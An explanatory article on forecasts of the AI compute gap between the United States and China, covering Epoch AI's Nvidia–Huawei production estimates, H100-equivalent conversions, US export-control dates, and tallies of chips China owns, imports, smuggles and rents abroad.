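# Forecasts of the AI compute gap between the United States and China, and how reliable they have been

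## What a forecast of the US–China compute gap measures

The AI compute gap between the United States and China is the difference in the computing power that each country can put into training and running AI models. That power comes from specialised processors called AI chips, which companies connect by the tens of thousands in data centres. American firms design the strongest ones, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted their sale to China. Neither government publishes a full count of the chips, so analysts estimate how many each country has, makes and can use, and many project the gap several years ahead.

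In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimated that the American company Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much AI compute in 2026 as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce about four times as many chips, 5.9 million to Huawei's 1.5 million, and the rest of the gap comes from Nvidia's chips being more powerful on average. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips with the same peak arithmetic speed. It estimates 23 million H100e for Nvidia and 880,000 for Huawei, or about 3.9 H100e per Nvidia chip and 0.6 per Huawei chip.

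Epoch's factor of 25 compares what Nvidia and Huawei make in one year, which is different from China being 25 times behind. Huawei represents China in the comparison, but Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others also design AI chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese output, so including the others would add about a quarter to Huawei's figure. Nvidia represents the United States even less well, since Google, AMD and Amazon also supply AI chips and Nvidia sells to customers all over the world. The comparison also uses the chips' rated speed. Epoch thinks the gap in real use is probably wider because Huawei's software is less mature.

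### What an AI chip is made of, and who makes it

"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished device, called a package. A modern AI package mainly contains logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies that store data and feed it to the logic dies. Both rest on an interposer, usually another slab of silicon, whose dense copper wiring carries data between them. Factories can't make a logic die larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

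No company makes all of this alone. Nvidia designs its chips, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates the logic dies, and SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply the HBM. In China, Huawei designs its chips, SMIC fabricates the logic dies, and CXMT and the smaller XMC are starting to produce HBM. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) explains that SMIC is at a disadvantage because the Dutch firm ASML makes almost all advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and export controls keep the best of them out of China.

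The number of packages a company can finish depends on its scarcest part, which Epoch thinks is high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for Huawei in 2026. "Chinese production" is also ambiguous, because the chips Huawei sells can contain foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 carry Chinese-made HBM. The others rely on a foreign stockpile, smuggled memory or a slower type of memory. Nvidia's lead in 2026 is 25 times if Epoch counts all of Huawei's chips, and nearly 200 times if it counts only those with Chinese HBM.

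### Stock, production and access

Epoch's figure of 25 is a ratio of production, the computing power that a company or country makes in a year. A country's stock is all the computing power it has at a given date. The stock grows each year by what the country makes and keeps plus what it imports, legally or not, and shrinks as old chips fail or go out of use. Access is the computing power a country's companies can use, including chips they rent abroad.

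These can differ a great deal. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, forecast that the United States would have a stock of 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China roughly 4.6 million (one heading in the paper has 4.8 million). That is a threefold gap, compared with Epoch's 25-fold gap, and most of the difference comes from definitions. CSIS counted chips without weighting them for performance, and noted that the gap in compute would be larger. It also counted imported chips. Of the Chinese total, 2.69 million were Nvidia models cut down for the Chinese market and 1.9 million were Ascends. A country that imports more than half its chips can have a sizable stock and very little production. CSIS left out smuggled chips, which it considered too hard to quantify, and Chinese use of foreign clouds.

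The omission of remote access matters more each year. Remote access means using chips in someone else's data centre over the internet, usually by renting them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that under older US guidance the rental itself fell outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If so, Chinese companies could use a third more compute than is located in China at the end of 2026, and 50% more at the end of 2027.

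A chip's location, owner and user can be in different countries, so a forecast has to distinguish them. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, provides Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). An analyst would assign the chips in the Malaysian data centres to Malaysia if counting by location, to China if counting by user, and to Singapore if counting by owner, assuming Megaspeed owns them. US agencies are also investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. US regulators draw the same distinctions between location, owner and user. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets one policy for buyers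 located in China and another for Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere, and it requires exporters to list remote users separately.

Total national compute may be the wrong thing to forecast, even if the forecast is correct. CSIS argues that China needs only enough compute in one place for at least one laboratory to match its American rivals, rather than parity overall. It estimated that China already had enough chips to match the largest US training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 processors, and could perhaps match clusters of 300,000 or 500,000. CSIS concedes that this argument weakens as clusters grow, because China's total supply would start to limit its best laboratory if a single leading model takes millions of chips by 2030. The argument also assumes that Beijing can pool its chips, but Blablová and Rahman describe domestic chips as spread across dozens of developers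 in 2025. The ratio of national stocks is a better guide to how many people a country's AI services can reach, or how many experiments its companies can run, than to whether its best laboratory can train one large model.

### Ratio, share, difference and lag

After choosing which quantity to compare, analysts state the gap in four ways. The ratio is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. The share is the inverse, so if the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's is 25, Huawei makes 4% of what Nvidia makes. Some writers instead give the follower's share of the combined total. The two shares are nearly equal when the ratio is 25, but in the CSIS forecast China has 32% of the US count and 24% of the combined total. The difference is the leader's compute minus the follower's. The lag is the number of years since the leader had as much compute as the follower has now.

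The lag follows from the ratio and the leader's rate of growth. If the leader's output multiplies by *g* every year, then some number of years ago it was smaller than today by *g* raised to that number. Setting this equal to the ratio gives

lag = ln(ratio) / ln(*g*)

For a ratio of 25 and a leader that grows 2.2 times a year, the lag is 3.22 / 0.79, or about four years. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch's report, also puts Huawei around four years behind in compute production. The result is sensitive to *g*. If the leader grows 3 times a year, the same ratio gives a lag of 2.9 years, and if it grows 1.5 times a year, the lag is almost eight. Faster growth gives a shorter lag because the leader passed the follower's level more recently. Strictly, *g* should be the leader's past growth, whereas Epoch's projection for Nvidia, from 23 million H100e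 in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, implies future growth of about 2.1 times a year.

Somala and Bye also put Huawei four years behind in single-chip performance. Huawei's Ascend 950 has half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which began shipping in 2022. The two lags are separate measurements and need not be equal.

A country four years behind in compute catches up only if its compute grows faster than the leader's. If both grow 2.2-fold a year, the ratio stays at 25 and the lag at four years, while the absolute difference more than doubles annually. If the follower's compute instead grows 3-fold a year, closing the gap takes a little over ten years.

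The measures can also move in opposite directions. The table applies all four to Epoch's figures, in H100e. The differences and lags are calculated from those figures, using a growth rate of 2.2 times a year for Nvidia.

| Year and Huawei's memory supply | Nvidia | Huawei | Ratio | Huawei as share of Nvidia | Difference | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 23 million | 0.88 million | about 25 | about 4% | 22 million | 4 years |
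| 2026, Chinese HBM only | 23 million | about 0.12 million | nearly 200 | 0.5% | 23 million | 6.7 years |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | nearly 100 million | just under 1 million | about 100 | 1% | nearly 100 million | 5.8 years |

Over the two years between the last two rows, Huawei halves the ratio, doubles its share and cuts its lag behind Nvidia by almost a year, but the difference more than quadruples. A writer could accurately cite these rows to show either that China is catching up or that it is falling further behind.

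### The export controls, by date

Every forecast assumes some set of US rules, and the rules have changed often.

- 7 October 2022: the US government introduced controls on advanced computing chips and on the means of making them, the starting point for everything since, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
- 17 October 2023: two further rules, on chipmaking machines and on advanced chips, tightened the limits on what China can buy and what it can manufacture.
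- 2 December 2024: new controls covered HBM and more chipmaking equipment, and brought more foreign-made goods under US jurisdiction, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) sets out.
- January 2025: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks for chip foundries and packaging firms. The same month brought the AI Diffusion Rule, a wider licensing framework. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework's new requirements, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.
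- April 2025: the Commerce Department required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. In July Nvidia announced that it would receive licences to resume sales.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, with shipments of each product capped at half of its US volume.
- 31 May 2026: BIS guidance confirmed that the licence requirement follows a buyer's headquarters, wherever the chips go. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces that requirement to November 2023.
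- 19 November 2026: a rule on remote access took effect. It requires licences for chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to Chinese-headquartered companies, and for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, by the account in VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

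### Who makes the forecasts

Research institutes such as Epoch publish the most detailed models of compute. Epoch releases its inputs with its results, so readers can change an assumption and recalculate. Think tanks often forecast in support of a policy. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that the best US chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and forecast that the ratio would reach seventeen by 2027. Its full title includes a call to keep the export controls. This policy aim does not make the forecast wrong, and the forecast is based on the companies' own roadmaps. Epoch later estimated a ratio of about 17.5 for the same year.

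Banks and market analysts mostly forecast sales. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites Bernstein's projection that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8%, and TrendForce's that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's high-end market in 2026. Investors need these figures, but they are easily mistaken for forecasts of compute. If Nvidia left China altogether, Huawei's market share would jump even if Huawei made no more chips.

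Nvidia has a stake because it wants to sell to China. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, claimed in 2025 that China was "right behind us". If China is nearly level, withholding chips achieves little. Huang also lobbied President Trump to let H20 sales continue, warning that Nvidia would otherwise lose $5.5 billion. Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch, agreed that the best Chinese chip had narrowed its deficit from tenfold in 2018 to about threefold in 2025, but concluded that China was not about to overtake the United States, mainly because it could not make enough chips.

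A Huawei executive has claimed that Chinese chip firms have largely overcome the US curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, but Huawei has customers to reassure. Chinese official bodies publish national targets for computing power, including 300 exaflops by 2025. CSIS suspects that such targets may be deliberately misleading, set high enough to signal intent but low enough not to alarm Washington, though it offers no evidence beyond the strategic logic. China's Foreign Ministry objects to the controls themselves, and in November 2026 it accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security".

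Reliance on a shared source may distort the forecasts more than any of these interests. CSIS based both its US and Chinese totals on shipment data from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry. Epoch based its projections to 2028 on SemiAnalysis's estimates of Chinese and worldwide memory wafers. Agreement between CSIS and Epoch may therefore reflect their shared source.

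## Converting different AI chips into one unit

Epoch's totals for Nvidia and Huawei add up chips that differ several-fold in speed. To add them, an analyst chooses one property, expresses each model as a multiple of a reference chip on that property, and multiplies by the number of chips of that model. H100-equivalents are based on peak arithmetic speed, with the H100 as the reference chip.

### From rated speed to H100-equivalents

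Chipmakers publish peak speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). A teraFLOPS (TFLOPS) is a trillion operations a second and a petaFLOPS (PFLOPS) is a thousand trillion. A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, or how many bits it uses for each number. FP16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed but makes the numbers less precise. The H100 peaks at 989 TFLOPS in FP16 and 1,979 in FP8.

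Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chips sold by the main designers, uses 8-bit speed because AI companies now widely run models in 8-bit formats and the major labs also train in them. The calculation is

H100e = (chip's peak 8-bit speed / 1,979 TFLOPS) × number of chips

The Ascend 950DT, which Huawei plans to release in the last quarter of 2026, peaks at 1,000 TFLOPS in FP8, compared with 1,979 TFLOPS for the H100. Each chip is therefore worth about 0.505 H100e, and a million of them would be about 505,000 H100e.

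Huawei's older 910C doesn't support FP8 natively, so Epoch AI divides its FP16 speed, 780 TFLOPS, by the H100's, which gives 0.79 H100e. The 910C's factor is higher than the 950's because Huawei shrank the two logic dies from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400 for the 950, probably so that more of them would work. Epoch estimates about 1.07 million 950-series chips and 430,000 910Cs for 2026. Multiplying each number by its factor gives roughly 540,000 and 340,000 H100e, which add up to Epoch's total of 880,000 for Huawei.

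The table gives conversion factors for the main chips, calculated from peak speeds listed by Blablová and Rahman, by Epoch, and in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The factors for chips not yet on sale are based on the makers' plans.

| Chip | Peak speed used (TFLOPS) | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1,979 in FP8 | 1 |
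| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 2,250 in FP16 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 2,500 in FP16 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia R200, or Rubin (2026) | 17,500 in FP8 | 8.8 |
| Huawei 910B (2022) | 280 to 400 in FP16 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Huawei 910C (2024) | 752 to 800 in FP16 | 0.76 to 0.81 |
| Huawei 950PR and 950DT (2026) | 1,000 in FP8 | 0.5 |
| Huawei 960DT (2027) | 2,000 in FP8 | 1.0 |
| Huawei 970 (2028) | 3,600 in FP8 | 1.8 |
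| Huawei 980 (2029) | 7,200 in FP8 | 3.6 |

On this measure, Huawei's 910C fell short of the H100. The company's first chip to match the H100 would be the 960DT, five years after the H100 went on sale.

The ranges for the 910B and 910C come from conflicting specifications. According to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), sources usually quote 320 TFLOPS for the 910B, but its variants run from 280 to 400. Even if the count is exact, 100,000 910Bs could therefore equal anywhere from 28,000 to 40,000 H100e. To account for this, the paper draws a speed at random from the range many times and reports the spread of totals.

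Sparsity can cause a larger error. A chip's dense speed is its speed when it performs every multiplication, and its sparse speed, often twice as high, is its speed when it can skip many multiplications by zero. Tom's Hardware lists Nvidia's H200 at 4 PFLOPS in FP8. This is almost certainly a sparse figure, because it is twice the H100's dense speed and the H200 is mainly an H100 with better memory. Comparing it with the 950DT's 1 PFLOPS suggests a fourfold gap, but the like-for-like gap is twofold.

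### Total processing power

US export rules use a related measure, total processing power (TPP), also called total processing performance. It equals trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 in FP8, and almost the same in FP16, where the chip is about half as fast but each operation has twice the bits. The 950DT's TPP is 8,000 in either FP8 or FP4. The ratio of 8,000 to 15,832 is again 0.505, so TPP and H100e agree for this pair.

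The Institute for Progress calculates that the H100 and H200 exceed the export threshold for total processing performance (TPP) almost tenfold, which implies a limit of around 1,600. The 950DT would be at about five times that limit.

TPP makes it harder to change a comparison by quoting a different number format, but it only works fully if a chip's speed doubles when the number length halves. Nvidia built the B300 to be unusually fast at 4-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is 40,000 based on its 2,500 TFLOPS in FP16 but 54,000 based on its 13,500 TFLOPS in FP4. The B300's TPP is therefore 5 times the 950DT's using the FP16 figure and 6.75 times using the FP4 figure.

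### One pair of chips, several gaps

Buyers pay for more than a chip's arithmetic. The next table compares the 950DT and the B300 on other features. The figures are Epoch's, except for the B300's memory capacity, which comes from Blablová and Rahman. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its logic dies.

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | B300's lead |
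|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 speed | 2 PFLOPS | 13.5 PFLOPS | 6.75 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2 times |
| Memory capacity | 144 GB | 288 GB | 2 times |
| Assumed price | $20,000 | $40,000 | |
| FP4 speed per dollar | 0.10 TFLOPS | 0.34 TFLOPS | 3.4 times |
| Bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | level |

The per-dollar rows are the least certain, because the 950DT has no authoritative price and Epoch assumed $20,000. If the 950DT cost $30,000, the B300 would offer about 5 times as much speed per dollar and would also lead in bandwidth per dollar, by 50%.

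Comparing chip budgets across years is also misleading. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips sold in early 2023 delivered about 560 billion bit-operations per second (the same measure as TPP, in smaller units) per dollar, rising to 1.4 trillion by the end of 2025. At $20,000, the Ascend 950DT delivers 400 billion per dollar. If China matched American chip spending in 2026 but bought Ascends at that price, it would get less than a third of the peak compute.

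### Which measure suits which work

Training a large model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic over weeks or months, so a chip's peak FP8 or FP16 speed is a reasonable first measure. Thousands of chips must also exchange results constantly during training, and they sit idle while they wait for data.

Running a trained model, called inference, has two stages. In the first, prefill, the chips read the prompt. They can process many tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so they do a lot of arithmetic for each byte they fetch from memory, and peak speed is again the better guide. In the second, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to fetch the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and the stored context of the conversation from memory.

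Suppose a model must read 100 GB of weights to generate each token. A chip with 4 TB/s of bandwidth can read them 40 times a second, so it can generate at most 40 tokens a second for one user, however fast its arithmetic is. One read of the weights can serve many users at once, but the chip must still read each user's context separately. Bandwidth per dollar, on which the 950DT and B300 may be equal, therefore matters to a company that mostly generates text.

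Huawei designed the two versions of its 950 chip around the different bandwidth needs of prefill and decode. The 950PR, for prefill, has 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and the 950DT, for decode, has 4 TB/s. Both have the same compute die and are rated at 0.5 H100e, so they count equally in an H100e total.

Epoch also restated its production estimates in memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic. Counting only chips with Chinese-made HBM, it puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1.4% of Nvidia's by bandwidth and 0.5% by arithmetic. For 2028, the figures are 3.2% and 1%. Huawei's share is therefore about three times as large by bandwidth, a bigger difference than Epoch expects from two years of growth. Even by bandwidth, Nvidia would still produce more than 30 times as much as Huawei in 2028.

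No fixed mix of speed and bandwidth suits every task. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, vary substantially in how much arithmetic they need relative to memory bandwidth and capacity. How an operator arranges the chips also matters. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of assigning prefill to one group of chips and decode to another, which puts more of the hardware to use without changing its peak speed or bandwidth.

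*Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) tries to improve on arithmetic speed as a unit by also counting memory and the links between chips. According to iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model has 262,000 tokens of context already stored and about 1,000 new tokens to read per request. A GB300, the B300 as Nvidia sells it in a rack, is worth 8 H200s on this index but about 2.5 by 8-bit speed. The capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026 on the index and 2.6 times by 8-bit speed.

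The index would probably narrow the gap with Huawei less than bandwidth alone does, because it also counts low-precision arithmetic, at which the B300 is strongest. The index also relies on predicted performance. When Epoch tested it with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, a GB300 achieved about half of the predicted throughput.

### What peak speed leaves out

Chips never reach their peak speed in practice, and the shortfall varies by chip. Blablová and Rahman cite tests in which the H100 achieved 700 to 750 TFLOPS in a 16-bit format, or 70–75% of its peak. For the 910C they rely on tests by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which put it at about 60% of the H100's performance. It isn't clear whether DeepSeek meant 60% of the H100's peak or 60% of what it achieves in practice. Blablová and Rahman assume the peak, which gives the 910C 593 TFLOPS, about 80% of its own peak, and makes its H100e factor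 of 0.76 a little low. If DeepSeek meant performance in practice, the 910C reaches only 420 to 450 TFLOPS, and 0.76 overstates it by about a quarter.

Software affects the result at least as much. On one type of Nvidia rack, SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. This nearly fivefold difference, with no change in H100e, is about as large as the B300's lead over the 950DT in 8-bit speed. Software also improves after a chip goes on sale. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, which covers an independent benchmark of training speed, reports that tuning raised Nvidia's results by 20–85% on the same hardware, and AMD's by about 20%.

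Most of this favours Nvidia. Its CUDA software is far more mature than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

Huawei could also improve through software, without making more chips, because Chinese developers who are short of compute have a strong reason to tune their code for Ascends. DeepSeek's V4, released as a preview in April 2026, may be a sign of this. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* notes that DeepSeek optimised the model for Ascend and that Reuters reported that some training was done on Ascend chips. However, Huawei did not specify which stage of training this was, and the later stages take much less compute than the first.

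### Large systems of weaker chips

Huawei mainly compensates for its weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts the system's speed at 300 PFLOPS, almost double that of Nvidia's rack, because it has five times as many chips, each with a third of the performance. In *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, Liao argues more generally that analysts should judge Huawei by its systems rather than its chips.

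Linking 384 Ascends lets a developer use a larger share of their peak speed, but it doesn't raise the peak, and those chips are then unavailable for anything else. Linking therefore matters more to what a Chinese laboratory can do with a given number of Ascends than to national totals in H100 equivalents, which already add up all the chips.

Linking more chips can also slow communication between them. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data to each other at full speed, 0.9 TB/s each. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 chips at a nominal 1 TB/s each, but through layers of racks and pods. That is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and data going to a distant chip may pass through congested links. Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show how much this matters. The design suits some work well, such as running models split into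 many small specialist parts that exchange very short messages.

*Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) describes a still larger system of 64 SuperPoDs with 524 exaflops in FP8 (an exaflop is 1,000 PFLOPS). Its roughly 524,000 chips provide about 265,000 H100e. The system uses 950DT chips, and Epoch expects Huawei to make only 320,000 of them in 2026. Colossus 2, the data centre of the American company SpaceX, has 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips, according to Hardwareluxx. At the factors above, that is about 1.4 million H100e, or about five times the compute of the Huawei system from nearly the same number of chips.

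### Why gigawatts overstate China's share

Some analysts measure compute by the electrical power that the chips or data centres draw. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at 11.5% of the world's AI compute in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e, because Chinese hardware does less arithmetic per watt. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, the 910C does about 1.1 TFLOPS per watt in FP16, compared with 2.1 for the B300. Europe 2031's two percentages imply a wider difference, with the rest of the world getting about 2.5 times as much compute per watt as China. China's older Ascends, which are less efficient than the 910C, probably explain part of this.

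The forecast uses gigawatts anyway, partly because governments plan electricity grids in them. Another reason is that it mainly compares the United States with Europe, which use the same chips, so measuring in gigawatts does not distort the comparison.

Growth in gigawatts can also be a misleading measure of growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e and uses 170 megawatts, and projects that it will have 141,000 H100e and use 351 megawatts in early 2028. Its power would double while its compute grew by about three quarters. Power figures also depend on what they include, since a whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated maximum of the chips inside it.

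### When the yardstick chip changes

Epoch chose the H100 as its unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. As the H100 ages, some analysts measure in B300-equivalents (B300e) instead. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), for example, describes the B30A, a chip Nvidia proposed for China, as half a B300 in both performance and price. The B30A therefore counts as 0.5 B300e, or about 1.25 H100e.

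Measured by 8-bit speed, one B300 is about 2.5 H100e, so Epoch's 2026 totals become roughly 9.1 million B300e for Nvidia and 350,000 for Huawei. The ratio between them is unchanged. But comparing an old total in H100e with a new one in B300e, without converting, would make the new total look about 60% too small.

A single conversion factor is enough only if the number format stays the same. The 950DT equals 0.2 B300e in FP8 (8-bit) speed and 0.15 in FP4 (4-bit) speed. Huawei's 960PR, planned for 2027, would equal 0.4 in FP8 but 0.6 in FP4, because Huawei designed it to be especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic. Switching to FP4 would lower Huawei's total in 2026 and could raise it in 2028. Converting an old total to FP4 requires knowing how many chips of each model it included.

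## Counting the AI chips each country already has

Converting chips into H100e is easier than counting them, because chipmakers publish their chips' speeds but rarely say how many of each model they have sold. Buyers disclose even less. Some analysts therefore estimate total sales, some look for the data centres where the chips run, and some estimate how much work a country's AI services do and infer how many chips that requires.

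### Adding up sales

Epoch AI's sales database is the usual source for the world total. When Epoch released it on 8 January 2026, the total was just over 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch has since estimated about 20 million for the end of 2025, of which more than 10 million were sold that year.

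The best-documented part is Nvidia's. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, Nvidia reports what it earns each quarter from AI processors and servers. Epoch takes off a few per cent for software and cloud services, divides the rest among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, and then calculates

chips sold = revenue from that model / average price

Revenue is public, but prices are known mostly from secondhand reports. Reported prices for an H100 range from about $20,000 to $40,000, depending on the year, the buyer and whether the price includes part of a server.

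Jensen Huang disclosed that by October 2025 Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell counts as about 2.4 H100e, so if Huang's figures are right, Epoch's total for these chips is about 0.8 million H100e too low, or 7%.

The error could be larger for Google, which doesn't disclose how many of its TPU chips it has. Epoch uses the AI revenue of Broadcom, the company that has the TPUs made, to estimate that Google spent about $12 billion on them in 2025. It works out the price per chip from the production cost and Broadcom's profit margin, which it thinks is between 50% and 65%. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at the lower margin and nearly $2,900 at the higher one, so the same spending would buy about 40% more chips at the lower margin. Epoch AI's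 *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

Huawei publishes nothing comparable, so Epoch combines other analysts' estimates, which disagree. For 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated 152,000 of the older 910B chips and 653,000 of the 910C, while the broker Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department estimated a total of only 200,000 Ascend chips, perhaps because it counted only those made entirely in China. Epoch mostly followed SemiAnalysis, which gives far more detail, and settled on 200,000 of the 910B and 600,000 of the 910C. That comes to 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's estimate comes to about 390,000 H100e at Epoch's conversion rates, well below that interval, so anyone who thinks Bernstein might be right would need a wider one. Adding 180,000 H100e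 for 2024 brings Epoch's two-year total for Huawei to 710,000.

Cambricon's chips are easier to count because the company is listed in Shanghai and has to publish accounts. It reported selling 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch subtracts about 7,200 small chips meant for use outside data centres, a number it infers from their revenue. That leaves about 110,000 of the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main AI chip, at roughly 0.26 H100e each.

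Epoch AI's total of 20 million counts chips delivered, including some not yet installed in a data centre. It doesn't subtract chips that have worn out, and it leaves out smaller makers, which Epoch AI thinks account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute. The date of the count probably matters more than any of these. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, or grew about 30% every three months. Dividing a Chinese figure from December by a world figure from September would therefore overstate China's share by about 30%.

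### Dividing the sales between countries

Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100e. Total American ownership must be higher, since this leaves out SpaceX, the smaller cloud companies and all other American owners. However, the estimate is by owner, and these companies have data centres in many countries.

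For China, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts the models that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with the export controls, such as the H800 and H20, along with Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch leaves smuggled chips out of the Chinese count. They are still in the world total because Nvidia sold them, so in effect Epoch credits them to other countries.

The most detailed tally for China is in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. In the supply half, Aqib Zakaria adds up four sources of compute.

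| Source of compute | H100e | 90% range | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | H20 (224,000 H100e), H800 (116,000), A100 (62,000), A800 (38,000), some AMD chips |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 140,000 in 2024 and 312,000 in 2025 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Huawei (701,000), Alibaba (70,500), Cambricon (44,000), Hygon (27,000), Baidu (26,000), five smaller makers |
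| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Mostly data centres in Southeast Asia |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino gives the total as 2.7 million, but the components add up to slightly over 2.8 million. Both figures estimate the chips China has access to, including rented ones. Without those, the stock inside China is about 1.8 million H100e, and Zakaria estimated the smuggled part of that by simulation from reported cases. The share made up by Nvidia's H20 depends heavily on the unit. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which account for three quarters of its legal imports by number but just under half of the imported compute, because each is worth only 0.15 H100e. Zakaria points out that an H20 may be better than an H100 at running models because of its high memory bandwidth.

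The range of 1.8 to 4.8 million is probably too wide. Its ends are the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures, so the total would fall that far out only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. A rough calculation gives 2.2 to 4.0 million if the errors are unrelated, though they may not be entirely, since a Chinese company that can rent chips abroad has less reason to buy smuggled ones.

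ChinaTalk's count is also not fully independent of Epoch's. Zakaria took the figures for legal imports and Huawei chips from Epoch's data, and together these make up nearly two thirds of the stock inside China. Any error in Epoch's 910C figures therefore carries over to ChinaTalk's count. Where the two differ, Epoch has the better evidence. ChinaTalk puts Cambricon's sales to date at 170,000 chips, while Epoch's reading of Cambricon's accounts supports about 135,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. A few months of sales in 2026 might explain some of the gap, which is about 9,000 H100e and makes little difference to the total.

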